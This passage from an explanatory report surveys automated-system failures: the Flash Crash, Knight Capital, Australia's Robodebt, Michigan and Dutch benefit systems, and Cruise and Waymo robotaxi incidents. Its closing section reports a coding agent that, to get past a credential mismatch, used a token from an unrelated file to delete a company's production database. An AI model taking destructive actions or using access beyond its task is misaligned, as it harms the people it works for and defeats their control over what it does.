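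The Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 ‘flash crash’ gets no jail for spoofing* (2020) says only that the trader's false orders "may have contributed" to the crash, which seems right. His guilty plea establishes that he manipulated the market, but not how much of the fall he caused. Data on completed trades can't establish that either, because a spoofer cancels most of his orders before anyone can accept them. In response to the case, CME Group (2015) repeated that the futures market had not caused the crash and claimed that regulators agreed. This is hard to reconcile with the official report, which places the first collapse in E-mini futures.

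The best-supported explanation is still that a large automatic sale took place when there were few buyers, and that other programs amplified its effect. The sale's size alone was not enough to cause the crash, because the same company had carried out a sale at least as large in the year before the crash.

### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

An automated system can also ruin its owner even if other firms' programs play no part. Knight Capital, an American brokerage, used a program called SMARS to carry out its customers' orders. For each customer's "parent" order, SMARS sent smaller "child" orders to the market until it had bought or sold the number of shares ordered.

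When Knight updated the program in 2012, a technician failed to copy the new code to one of the servers and no colleague checked the work, according to Feldman in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*. The old code on that server had once included a counter that stopped the child orders when the parent order was complete, but Knight had since moved the counter elsewhere in the program and never retested the old code without it. On 1 August, according to UNSW's *SEC charges Knight Capital with violations of market access rule*, orders eligible for a new New York Stock Exchange scheme for small investors activated the old code, which kept sending orders because it could not detect when it had filled one.

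According to the SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings*, Knight had 212 small customer orders to process, but in 45 minutes SMARS sent millions of orders and made over 4 million trades in 154 stocks, totaling more than 397 million shares. *Knight Capital Agrees to $12 Million Settlement for 2012 Errors* (2015) reports that Knight lost over $460 million. The firm missed a chance to prevent this when it ignored dozens of error messages before the faulty orders began.

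The SEC fined Knight $12 million for inadequate safeguards, in its first case under a rule on firms' access to the market (SEC, 2013). A second technician comparing the servers could have found the fault, and a simple limit could have stopped the program from buying more shares than an order called for. Ordinary checks like these would have done much less to prevent the Flash Crash, because the dangerous behaviour appeared only when the programs ran together in a market short of buyers. Tested alone, the fund's program would have sold 9% of volume, as instructed, and a market maker's program would have stopped when prices moved too far.

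### Circuit breakers

Within weeks of the crash, the SEC announced circuit breakers for every share in the S&P 500. These rules halt or restrict trading when prices move too far too fast. According to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, the circuit-breaker trial began in June 2010, and a trial of new procedures for cancelling mistaken trades began in September.

In 2012 the SEC approved a more precise system. *Limit Up-Limit Down*, a Nasdaq list of questions and answers, explains that it sets a band around a share's average price over the previous five minutes and prevents trades outside it. If no trade can take place inside the band for 15 seconds, trading in the share pauses for five minutes. If the average is $40 and the band is 10% either way, nobody can sell below $36, so a bid of one cent cannot be filled. CME Group's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes a similar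 protection for futures, a two-minute pause if S&P 500 futures move more than 3.5% within an hour outside American trading hours.

These rules stop all trading in a share or contract at once. During the crash, the exchange's pause in E-mini trading gave buyers time to place orders before the next sale. But when individual market makers paused their own programs, others kept trading, and the remaining sellers found even fewer buyers.

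Price bands offer less protection against an error like Knight's. Knight lost an average of about $1.16 per share traded, and a firm can lose that much on an expensive share while the price stays within a 10% band. Only a limit on the firm's own orders reliably catches such a mistake.

A pause also cannot guarantee that buyers will return, especially if firms depend on the same model. Suppose each of ten market makers has a one in ten chance of withdrawing on a bad afternoon. The chance that all ten withdraw together is one in 10 billion if their decisions are independent, but one in ten if they all follow a single AI model. Real firms fall somewhere in between, since even in 2010 separate programs with different owners stopped in response to the same falling prices.

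## Robodebt and automated welfare debts in Australia

Robodebt was an Australian scheme for recovering overpaid welfare benefits. The Australian Public Service Commission's *Part A* dates it from July 2015 to November 2019, so the people responsible had more than four years to stop it, compared with only minutes in the Flash Crash. The scheme ran on fixed rules, with no machine learning. A computer at the Department of Human Services, which paid benefits, compared what people had told the department about their earnings with what their employers had told the tax office. The department then treated many of the differences as money owed.

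The main account comes from the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry led by the former judge Catherine Holmes. In its overview, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), the Commission called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". It heard from the mothers of two young men who had died by suicide after being pursued under the scheme, and was confident there had been other such deaths. Decisions about welfare debts can therefore be high-stakes, even though each one is only about money.

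### How averaging produced false debts

Australian law bases these benefits on what a person actually earns in each fortnight, so that someone who earns little or nothing in one fortnight gets help then. Employers told the tax office how much they had paid someone over a longer period, often a whole financial year. To compare this total with fortnightly income, the computer divided it evenly among the fortnights in that period, a method called income averaging. If the averaged income for a fortnight was more than the person could earn before losing benefit, the computer recorded an overpayment.

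In a stylised example, someone earns A$26,000 in the first half of the year and nothing in the second half, when they claim benefit and truthfully report no income. The employer's record covers the whole year, so averaging assigns A$1,000 to each of 26 fortnights. If benefits fall by 50 cents for each dollar above A$150 a fortnight, each of the 13 workless fortnights yields a false debt of

0.5 × (A$1,000 − A$150) = A$425

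The total is 13 × A$425 = A$5,525. The department also charged a 10% penalty on debts, which would bring the bill to A$6,077.50. If the employer had given the correct dates, the computer would have spread the money over only the 13 working fortnights, and there would have been no debt. But the law let employers report the whole financial year as the period of work.

Averaging could also miss debts that people did owe. The next table applies the same invented rules, with a full benefit of A$600 a fortnight, to three people who each earn A$26,000 in the year.

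| Person | Earnings | Claimed the full benefit in | True debt | Debt by averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady worker who hid their income | A$1,000 in all 26 fortnights | All 26 fortnights | A$11,050 | A$11,050 |
| Half-year worker who was honest | A$2,000 in 13 fortnights | The 13 workless fortnights | A$0 | A$5,525 |
| Half-year worker who hid their income | A$2,000 in 13 fortnights | The 13 working fortnights | A$7,800 | A$5,525 |

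Averaging is exact for the steady worker. It gives the same answer for the other two, although one owes nothing and the other owes all the benefit they received. The parole forecasts that Recht describes had a similar limit, but nobody could have looked up which prisoners would reoffend, while these two workers could have been distinguished by checking a payslip.

Income averaging assumed steady earnings, which was a poor assumption for people on benefits. Peter Whiteford, who wrote a report on averaging for the Royal Commission, points out in The Conversation article *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* that many of them do not work standard full-time hours. Students are especially likely to have uneven incomes because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide.

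The department had evidence of the problem before the scheme began. According to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the report*, the department's own 2014 analysis found that just over 95% of debts calculated by averaging differed from the amounts staff had worked out by hand. That figure would count errors of any size, so it does not measure how much people were overcharged, but it was still a strong reason to check the debts before sending out bills.

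### How the burden of proof shifted

The department had compared its records with the tax office's for years, but it had used the differences only as a reason to investigate. Each year, staff reviewed about 20,000 files with the largest differences and the highest likelihood of overpayment. A compliance officer read the file, contacted the person and, if that did not settle the matter, required the employer to give more detailed pay information. Officers sometimes used averaging, but usually only when the person agreed that it matched their earnings.

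Robodebt made the employer's income total the main evidence and left the recipient to disprove it. A letter told people to go online and explain the difference between that total and the income they had reported. If they did not reply, or could not explain it, the computer averaged the income and the department raised a debt. Even an honest reply could lead to a debt. Some people confirmed the employer's figure because it was what they had earned that year, and nobody had warned them that the department would then spread it over fortnights in which they had not worked.

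The department could have predicted that many people would not reply, because about 60% had not responded in its 2015 pilot. It used the contact details it had on file, although some people had stopped claiming years earlier and had since moved. By 27 January 2017, the department had raised debts based on averaged income against 99,404 people, 76% of the people its online system had dealt with.

People who did reply often had trouble proving their case. The reviews went back as far as five years, but the department's website had told people to keep payslips for six months. Some employers had closed or would not help. The department left its compliance staff's phone number off the letters to make people respond online, and its debt notices did not explain how it had calculated the debt.

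Officials defended averaging as a "last resort" for people who had been given a chance to answer. An agency cannot wait forever for a reply, and some recipients had been overpaid, but a failure to reply is not evidence of what a person earned in a particular fortnight five years earlier. The department also had legal powers to demand information, including from employers, and its letters to recipients did not invoke them. In September 2019 the Solicitor-General, one of the government's most senior lawyers, advised that averaged data alone could not establish a debt. The department would also need evidence that the person had earned a steady income over exactly the period the employer had declared.

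The department also pointed out that about 80% of the letters it sent in the second half of 2016 had resulted in a debt. Critics called the other 20% an error rate. Neither figure measures accuracy, because many of those debts came from income averaging, and sending a letter may have been reasonable even when it didn't result in a debt.

### What automation added

Involving staff in Robodebt decisions did not remove the error of income averaging, because they applied the same rule as the computer. The department began the scheme in July 2015 with a manual version, in which staff handled the cases but still relied on the tax data if the recipient did not reply. In early 2017, after public criticism, the minister, Alan Tudge, required a manual step before any averaging. According to the Attorney-General's Department's summary, between 52% and 66% of debts in the years that followed were still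 calculated with averaging.

Automation increased the scale and speed of the reviews. In September 2016 the department went from a trial with about 1,000 people to sending 20,000 letters a week, as many as the number of people its staff had previously reviewed in a year. The rapid expansion left no time for serious faults to be found. The system sometimes deleted income that people had declared, and it could count the same earnings twice when two versions of an employer's name did not match. The department had planned to test the screens with users in 2017, after the launch.

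Automation also moved the work of checking from the department to the public. When an officer had to investigate each file, the department had a reason to choose only the most promising ones. An automatic letter cost it very little, but the recipient might have to search for payslips and telephone old employers. The first plan covered 866,857 possible overpayments. If each took the recipient three hours to answer, that would be about 2.6 million hours of work outside the department's budget. The Commission thought the old manual reviews had probably already found most of the money. Nobody knows how many of the recovered debts were smaller than the cost of recovering them.

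Automation also distanced the department from the people it assessed. An officer who telephones someone may learn that they are ill, or were a student that year. Robodebt's software could act only on the data its rules covered. According to the Commission's findings, reported in iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*, those rules stayed in place until a person changed them. Some people first heard of their debt from a debt collector. Staff who worked on the cases could see what was going wrong. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, warned her superiors in early 2016 that the process did not gather the information needed to calculate a debt. In January 2017 she wrote to the head of the department, Kathryn Campbell, who in the Commission's view failed to engage with her concerns.

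Successful appeals corrected individual debts but did not change the rule used to calculate them. In March 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard welfare appeals, ruled that averaging could not prove a debt. The department did not appeal. It followed the tribunal's orders in the cases it lost, but its automated system kept using averaging to issue debts to thousands of other people. Because the tribunal did not publish decisions at this level, other recipients had little chance of learning about the ruling.

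Automation contributed to Robodebt's harm, although people chose the method and better software would only have averaged more reliably. The policy would have made little sense without automation, because its promised savings depended on having almost no staff involved. The Commission similarly named the removal of the human element as a key factor in the harm.

### What officials knew

In late 2014 lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare law, warned that averaging might not be consistent with the legislation. In a February 2015 briefing, officials told the Minister for Social Services, Scott Morrison, that the law would have to change. He agreed that officials should develop the plan. The proposal that went to Cabinet weeks later did not mention averaging. It stated that no legislation was needed and that the way of assessing income would stay the same.

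Morrison told the Commission that officials had described averaging to him as an established practice. The Commission rejected this as untrue. It found that he had allowed Cabinet to be misled because he did not ask why the legal advice had apparently changed. It also found that some officials knew the proposal was misleading.

By January 2017 newspapers were running many stories about people with demonstrably wrong debts. The government defended the scheme, and the Department of Social Services misled the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies. In August 2018 a law firm advised the department in a draft that averaging was not permissible, but nobody acted on the advice or had it finalised. Two recipients, Madeleine Masterton and Deanna Amato, took their cases to the Federal Court in 2019. The government announced on 19 November that it would stop raising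 debts from averaged data alone, and it settled Amato's case soon afterwards, with the court declaring that such data could not establish a debt.

Whether the false debts were unintended depends on whose approval counts. A caseworker with the half-year worker's payslips would not have raised the A$5,525 debt, but caseworkers could not change the method, as Cabinet could. Ministers who had read only the proposal could fairly say they had never approved averaging, so for them the false debts were unintended. The officials who knew about the 2014 analysis and the legal advice had accepted a method they had good reason to think would bill people wrongly. From early 2017 the ministers in charge of the scheme also had good reason to think so, and the debts raised after that are better described as accepted harm than as unintended outcomes.

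The law required debts to be based on actual fortnightly income, so neither an official nor a computer program could lawfully raise a debt from an average alone, whether or not the amount was accurate.

### Refunds, settlements and official findings

In 2020 the government agreed to refund A$746 million to about 381,000 people and to write off debts totalling A$1.751 billion. The second figure probably includes the first, since *Fearful and forceless*, an opinion article by Jones, puts all the averaged debts at A$1.73 billion, claimed from 433,000 people, or about A$4,000 each. The Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* puts the number of victims at more than 500,000, which may include people who received a letter but no averaged debt. The refunds covered every debt based even partly on averaging, including those of some people who had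 been overpaid, so these totals do not measure how much money was falsely claimed.

The scheme also lost money. The government had budgeted for savings of A$4.772 billion. The Commission estimated that the government saved A$406 million and spent A$971 million running and winding up the scheme, a net cost of A$565 million.

A class action settlement in 2020 added A$112 million in compensation. The victims' lawyers reopened the case after the Royal Commission uncovered new evidence, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million. Legal and administrative costs could raise this to A$548 million, according to TRT World's *Australia to pay $310 million to victims of the illegal welfare debt*. SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) reports that the settlement has since been approved and puts the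 total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion. The government also plans to exempt compensation for about 125,000 people from tax and from the income tests for benefits, according to AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free*.

The Royal Commission referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC), which at first declined to investigate. It decided to investigate after former High Court judge Geoffrey Nettle reconsidered the referrals, according to Monash Lens' *NACC investigation into Robodebt reveals public service corruption*. In March 2026, NACC (2026) announced that two of the six had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. NACC's *Operation Myrtleford executive summary* names them as Mark Withnell, who intentionally misled officials at the Department of Social Services in 2015, and Serena Wilson, who intentionally misled the Ombudsman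 in 2017. The NACC did not refer either for prosecution because there was not enough admissible evidence to prove an offence beyond reasonable doubt.

The Royal Commission recommended that agencies publish the rules behind automated decisions, explain them in plain language and offer a clear path to review. It also wanted a body with the power to audit such systems. A bill with some similar requirements reached the House of Representatives in September 2026, but the government has not published its own draft framework. Tin Tức's *Lo ngại rủi ro khi AI tham gia quyết định hành chính* (2026), a Vietnamese news report, describes a warning from Australia's Centre for Public Integrity about a tool that sets the level of home care for older people. The tool often underestimates what they need, and the staff who do the assessments may not correct its results.

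### Michigan and the Netherlands

Michigan's unemployment agency had already made much the same mistake. Its Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), introduced in October 2013, checked for differences between claimants' and employers' records and could make fraud findings without staff review. It sometimes spread a quarter's earnings evenly over the weeks, and it could treat an unanswered online questionnaire as grounds for a fraud finding. Claimants then had to repay the benefit plus a penalty of up to four times the amount. When the agency reviewed 22,427 of the cases decided without staff, it found no fraud in 93% of them. A later review found that 44% of the fraud findings involving staff were also wrong. Staff may have prevented some errors, but they may also have handled different kinds of cases.

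In the Dutch childcare benefits affair, most of the damage came from what officials did after a computer model had selected claims to check. The tax authority began using the risk model in 2013 to choose benefit claims for staff to review. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that the model treated non-Dutch nationality as a risk factor, and that reviewers received no explanation of why a claim had scored highly. Officials could demand a whole year's benefit back over a small mistake, because they and the courts read the law as all or nothing. Many families faced bills for tens of thousands of euros. A parliamentary inquiry called their treatment an unprecedented injustice in December 2020, and the government resigned the following month. A fairer model would have spared some families an investigation, but any parent it selected could still have lost a year's benefit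 over a minor error.

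## Robotaxis and the Cruise accident of October 2023

On 2 October 2023, a driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi, a driverless taxi owned by the General Motors subsidiary Cruise. The robotaxi also hit her, stopped, and then pulled over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. As in the Dutch benefits affair, the most avoidable harm came from a rule about what to do next, which in this case was to pull over after a collision.

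In January 2024 Cruise (2024) released a report on the accident by Quinn Emanuel, a law firm representing Cruise and General Motors, and a redacted technical analysis that Cruise had commissioned from the engineering consultancy Exponent. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Koopman (2024) combined the timelines in the two documents and judged the car's design more harshly than either.

### The collision

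At about 9.29 p.m. the robotaxi and a Nissan were waiting side by side at a red light. After the light turned green, a pedestrian began to cross the far side of the junction against a "Do Not Walk" signal. She crossed the robotaxi's lane but stopped in the Nissan's because oncoming traffic blocked her way. The Nissan's driver hit her without braking and later fled. The table counts seconds from the moment the robotaxi hit her.

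| Seconds | Event | Robotaxi's speed |
|---|---|---|
| −7.9 | The pedestrian steps onto the crossing | 5.5 mph |
| −5.3 | She leaves the robotaxi's lane | 13.5 mph |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph | 17.6 mph |
| −0.78 | She lands in the robotaxi's lane | 18.4 mph |
| −0.25 | The robotaxi starts to brake and steer | 19.1 mph |
| 0 | The robotaxi hits her | 18.6 mph |
| 1.78 | The robotaxi stops | 0 |
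| 1.83 | The robotaxi moves off again | up to 7.7 mph |
| 8.8 | The robotaxi stops for good | 0 |

### Three errors in a row

Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed to the accident. The car followed its programming, but the information it acted on was false.

After the Nissan hit the pedestrian, the Cruise car's software tracked her only intermittently, and it last classified her correctly 0.3 seconds before the Cruise car hit her. The car braked because the software had detected something in the road ahead. By then she was so close to the front of the car that its lidar, which measures distances with laser light, could detect only one raised leg, bent out towards the next lane.

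The software then recorded a side impact, although the front bumper had hit the pedestrian. It located the impact using the pedestrian's last tracked position, and the tracking data were wrong. If it had recorded a frontal impact, the car would have made an emergency stop. The programmed response to this side impact was milder: the car was to stop in the outermost lane.

The car was already in the outermost lane, so even the milder response should have kept it there. But its map mislabelled the edge of the lane, and the software calculated that the car still had to move over. The car started moving again a twentieth of a second after stopping.

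If the software had recorded a frontal impact, or if the map had been right, the car would probably have stayed still. Recognising the object as a person would have made no difference, because after a collision the software treated everything except vehicles as a possible pedestrian. The design therefore allowed the car to hit a possible pedestrian and then drive on without anyone checking where that person was.

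The car finally stopped because its left rear wheel had turned by a different amount from the others, which the software treated as a loss of driving ability. A side camera showed the pedestrian's feet and lower legs the whole time, but the software never identified them. According to Koopman, the car might have dragged her up to 100 feet if the wheel discrepancy had not stopped it.

### Why the rule seemed sensible

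Other drivers could hit a car stopped in a traffic lane, and the car could block an ambulance. Cruise's robotaxis had already gotten stuck in San Francisco's streets and obstructed emergency crews, and the city had complained. A rule requiring the car to clear the lane after a minor collision addressed that complaint. Engineers call the intended result a minimal risk condition, although Koopman points out that the term only means a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash.

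The rule is safe if nobody is under the car or close beside it. The software could not reliably check this, and it was worst at locating people just after a collision, when the rule applied.

Pulling over at once can still be the better choice if such accidents are rare enough. Let *p* be the chance that someone is trapped under the car, and suppose that dragging a person is 1,000 times as bad as blocking a lane for a minute. Moving at once then does less harm on average only if

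*p* × 1,000 < 1

or in other words if the chance is below one in 1,000. The factor of 1,000 is invented, and some people would make it much larger. But the car had just hit an object that its software treated as a possible pedestrian, and then lost track of it, so *p* was almost certainly above the threshold.

The car could have waited with little harm, as the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado might have. Remote assistants in Arizona connected to the car within five seconds of the impact. One of them reported seeing the pedestrian flung onto the bonnet, and another saw that the car was already pulling over. The car moved off before they could give it any instruction. Koopman argues that it should have waited for them, even under pressure to keep traffic moving.

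### What a human driver could have done

A human driver would probably have hit the pedestrian too. Exponent assumed that people take 2 to 3 seconds to respond to an unexpected hazard at night, and that a car at the robotaxi's speed takes another 1.1 to 1.2 seconds to stop. That adds up to at least 3.1 seconds, but the Nissan hit the pedestrian only 2.9 seconds before the robotaxi did.

A computer can respond faster than a human driver. Exponent calculated that the robotaxi would have avoided the pedestrian if it had called for braking 0.78 seconds before the impact, just as she landed in its lane. Yet Exponent also concluded that the collision might have been unavoidable even if the software had reacted to the Nissan hitting her. This is hard to reconcile with its calculation, because the Nissan hit her two seconds before the robotaxi needed to call for braking. The software had predicted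 paths for the Nissan and the pedestrian that were consistent with the two colliding, but it checked only whether either path would cross the robotaxi's.

Koopman complains that the analysis keeps changing its standard of comparison. It excuses the late braking on the grounds that a person could not have braked in time, but it accepts the car's acceleration while the pedestrian was in its lane on the grounds that the software had predicted she would be gone when the car arrived. Koopman thinks the acceleration may have broken a California law that requires drivers to take care, and slow down as necessary, when they approach someone in a crosswalk.

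The robotaxi compares much less favourably with a human driver after the impact. Exponent accepts that an alert driver would have noticed some kind of collision and would not have driven on without investigating. A driver who had seen a woman fly off the next car and then felt a bump would have had a good idea where she was. The robotaxi's software had data on both events but did not connect them.

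Some human drivers would have behaved no better, since the Nissan's driver hit a woman in plain view and fled. That was one person's misconduct, but Cruise had installed the same collision response in its other cars, and it recalled 950 of them in November 2023.

### What Cruise told regulators

The remote assistants had evidence of the dragging within seconds, but that evidence took more than six hours to reach the people managing the crisis. At 3.45 the next morning, an engineer told colleagues that the car had moved with the pedestrian beneath it. More than 100 employees had this information before Cruise began briefing officials later that day.

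By then, according to Quinn Emanuel, Cruise's leaders were fixated on correcting news reports that blamed the robotaxi and left out the Nissan. They planned to show officials a 45-second video of the whole accident and let it "speak for itself", so they did not mention the dragging aloud. In three of the meetings, a poor internet connection probably kept officials from seeing the video clearly. San Francisco's transport, police and fire departments saw it and discussed the dragging with Cruise. Journalists saw only a shorter video that ended before the dragging.

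The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety, received the full video within hours, but Cruise's first two written reports to it omitted the dragging. Cruise kept its fleet on the road during the three weeks after the accident, and its chief executive called the event an extremely rare "edge case". California's Department of Motor Vehicles said it had learned of the dragging from another agency, and on 24 October it suspended Cruise's permit to run driverless cars. The chief executive later resigned, and the company cut 24% of its workforce.

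Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but concluded that the evidence it had reviewed did not establish that Cruise had set out to mislead them. That finding deserves some caution because the firm interviewed 88 current and former Cruise employees and contractors but no regulators, and could not establish for certain which video the Department of Motor Vehicles had seen. Koopman treats the episode as a cover-up. Whatever the motive, Cruise failed to point out the fact that officials most needed when deciding whether its other cars should stay on the road.

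### Waymo and stopped school buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights, because children may be crossing the road. On 22 September 2025, a robotaxi belonging to Waymo, Google's sister company, stopped for such a bus in Atlanta and then drove around it. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes how the car passed close to children who were getting off. NHTSA opened an investigation in October, and Waymo announced a recall in December.

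The cause resembled Cruise's pullover rule. Waymo had programmed its cars not to obstruct priority vehicles, which include school buses. According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), this feature did not cause the problem until a software release dated 20 August changed how the cars predicted other road users' behaviour. Some cars that had stopped for a school bus then calculated that they were in its way and drove on to clear the road, although a bus does not need to move while it is letting children off.

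The recall covered 3,067 vehicles. Waymo had already installed corrected software in all of them between 5 and 17 November. It knew of 12 citations related to the fault and no collisions. But the explanation may be incomplete. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025) reports that Atlanta's schools had counted six cases since May. Any that happened before the August release must have had another cause.

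In Austin, Texas, the school district had counted 19 cases since the start of the school year in which Waymo cars illegally passed stopped school buses. NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025) reports that, according to the district's lawyer, a student was still in the road in one case. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that five of the violations came in November, after Waymo had told the district about software updates. Those five are weak evidence that the updates failed, because Waymo did not finish installing them until 17 November. But the district recorded at least one more violation after that date.

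Austin's school district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road from 5.20 to 9.30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. (KSAT, *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping*, 2025). Waymo declined. Wilkins (2025), in *Waymo's Software Patch to Not Run Down Children Getting Off School Buses*, quotes the district's police chief as saying the company disagreed with the district's risk assessment. Waymo maintained that its updated cars handled school buses better than human drivers do. Education Week (2026) quotes Waymo's safety chief, Mauricio Peña, as saying the cars safely encountered thousands of school buses every week.

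Peña may be right about the rate, but Waymo knew by then that its cars sometimes broke this law. Each later violation was still unintended, since nobody at Waymo would have told a car to pass a bus that was loading children. But Waymo accepted the risk of more violations by running the cars during school hours. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman asks what evidence should make a company suspend a service in these circumstances, and notes that Waymo could have put safety drivers in the cars instead.

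NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the federal accident investigator, describes a case in which the software was more cautious than the person supervising it. At about 7.55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus was picking up students in Austin, and an empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. The car sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", although the bus had its red lights flashing and its stop arms out, and the car then drove past the bus.

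Five human drivers passed the same bus, four of them before the Waymo car moved and one after it. Waymo's car therefore did no worse than the drivers around it, and it would have done better if it had waited until the bus retracted its stop arms. Fixing the software fault described in the recall could not have prevented this violation, because the violation came from a person's wrong answer.

The violations continued. Another Waymo car passed a bus in Austin on 14 January, and Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* (2026) reports one more on 25 March. On 9 November 2026 NHTSA announced a recall query covering 2,895 vehicles, which is an inquiry into whether a recall has fixed the problem. Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that, according to the regulator, most of the incidents happened after Waymo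 finished installing the fix.

Waymo replied that it had greatly improved its cars' behaviour around school buses and had received no citations since March 2026. The lack of citations is some evidence of improvement, but the period includes a summer when most schools were closed, and violations do not always lead to citations; according to Waymo, the first known case of the fault did not lead to one.

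### Crash rates against human drivers

Passing a school bus does not count as a crash unless the car hits something, so none of these violations would appear in the crash figures that best support Waymo's case. The latest peer-reviewed comparison seems to be a 2025 study in *Traffic Injury Prevention* by Kusano, Scanlon and other Waymo researchers. It covers 56.7 million miles that Waymo's cars drove without a human driver, and sorts crashes into 11 types. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) summarises the study as finding the largest reduction against human drivers in collisions between vehicles at junctions. Single-vehicle crashes that caused injuries were also significantly less common.

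An earlier study by the same group, covering 7.1 million miles, found that Waymo's cars had 80% fewer crashes with reported injuries than human drivers and 55% fewer crashes reported to the police. These results depend partly on researchers' estimates of how many minor crashes people don't report.

*Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a study of 25.3 million Waymo miles, which found 88% fewer insurance claims for property damage and 92% fewer for bodily injury than drivers in general would have produced. The reductions were still 86% and 90% when Waymo was compared with newer cars with driver-assistance features, which suggests that using modern cars does not fully explain its advantage.

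These studies are not fully independent, because two of the Waymo researchers behind the 56.7-million-mile comparison, Tilia Gode and Trent Victor, also worked on the insurance study that the 25.3-million-mile analysis extends. But NPR reports that analyses by the website Ars Technica and the newsletter Understanding AI support Waymo's claim to be safer than human drivers. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* covers every company that reports crashes under a federal order, but it compares only the mix of crash types, so it cannot show how often any company's vehicles crash.

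The evidence shows that Waymo's cars probably injure fewer people per mile than human drivers in the cities where they operate. It does not cover other companies or places where Waymo has little experience. It is harder to determine how many miles it takes to prove that a car causes fewer deaths.

A low crash rate can also hide a dangerous rule. Before October 2023, Cruise's cars had driven more than five million miles without injuring a pedestrian. That record could not show how the collision response would work with a person under the car, because the situation had not come up. The case resembles Meehl's broken leg, except that Cruise's engineers did not need to wait for an example to ask what the car would do if the person it had just hit was underneath it.

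### The Santa Monica collision

On 23 January 2026, at about 8.30 a.m., a Waymo car hit a nine-year-old near a primary school in Santa Monica, California. According to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), the child had got out of a car in a queue and run into the road from behind a large SUV. The Waymo car was travelling at 17 mph and braked before hitting the child, who fell, then walked to the kerb and reported minor injuries.

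Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) presents the collision as evidence of the car's ability. It states that the car slowed to under 6 mph before contact, and that the company's peer-reviewed model predicts a fully attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph. The energy of a moving car rises with the square of its speed, so an impact at 14 mph has more than five times the energy of one at 6 mph. If the model is right, the car's quick braking probably spared the child a much worse injury.

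But the model puts the human driver in the same situation, including the car's speed when the child appeared. A driver who had slowed to 10 mph because children were arriving at school could not have hit the child at 14 mph, even without braking. NHTSA is investigating whether the car was cautious enough for a school at drop-off time, including how its software is meant to behave near schools and whether it obeys posted speed limits there. The speed limit was 25 mph where the collision happened, but a 15 mph zone ended about 40 feet away, which a car going 17 mph covers in 1.6 seconds.

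After the impact, the Waymo car stopped almost at once and stayed in its lane, as Cruise's robotaxi should have done. A remote assistant called 911 and only later directed the car to the kerb.

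## AI agents with access to live systems

On 24 April 2026, a coding agent working on a routine task met an obstacle and deleted a company's database to get around it. Engineers at Cruise had written the rule that made its robotaxi pull over and could have examined it before the accident, but nobody had written a rule telling the coding agent to delete the database.

The company was PocketOS, which makes software that car rental firms use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. Its founder, Jer Crane, gave a detailed account the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent ran in Cursor, a coding tool, and used Claude Opus 4.6, a language model from Anthropic. PocketOS kept its data with Railway, a cloud provider.

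### Nine seconds

The agent was working in PocketOS's staging environment, a separate copy of the software for testing changes before customers see them. It hit a credential mismatch, meaning roughly that the login details in one place did not match those in another. The agent tried to fix this by deleting a volume, a block of storage on Railway's servers.

The agent needed a token, a string of characters that acts as a password for programs, to delete the volume. It found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token so that PocketOS could add and remove web addresses, and he did not know that it could also delete storage. The agent used it to send a single request, and Railway's system deleted the volume in nine seconds without requiring confirmation. The volume held the production database, the live records that PocketOS's customers were using.

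The ordinary backups were lost too, because Railway stored them in the same volume. The newest copy Crane could access was three months old. The next day, a Saturday, people arrived to collect rental cars from firms that no longer had any record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping those firms rebuild the bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. Some of his newest customers were missing from the restored database, but the payment system continued to bill them.

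### What PocketOS got back

Reports conflict on whether the missing three months of data were ever recovered. Jacobs (2026), in *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)*, described the loss as permanent. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), a machine-written entry in a register of AI incidents, records "significant data loss". Both match Crane's first post, which he wrote more than 30 hours after the deletion, when Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover anything.

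Crane and Railway have both since said that the data was recovered. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) reproduces a post dated 27 April in which Crane thanks God for the recovery. Abdelwahab writes in Railway's account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, that the customer has all its data again. Railway keeps "disaster backups" at another site, and the agent's request had only made the backups look unavailable on the customer's screen.

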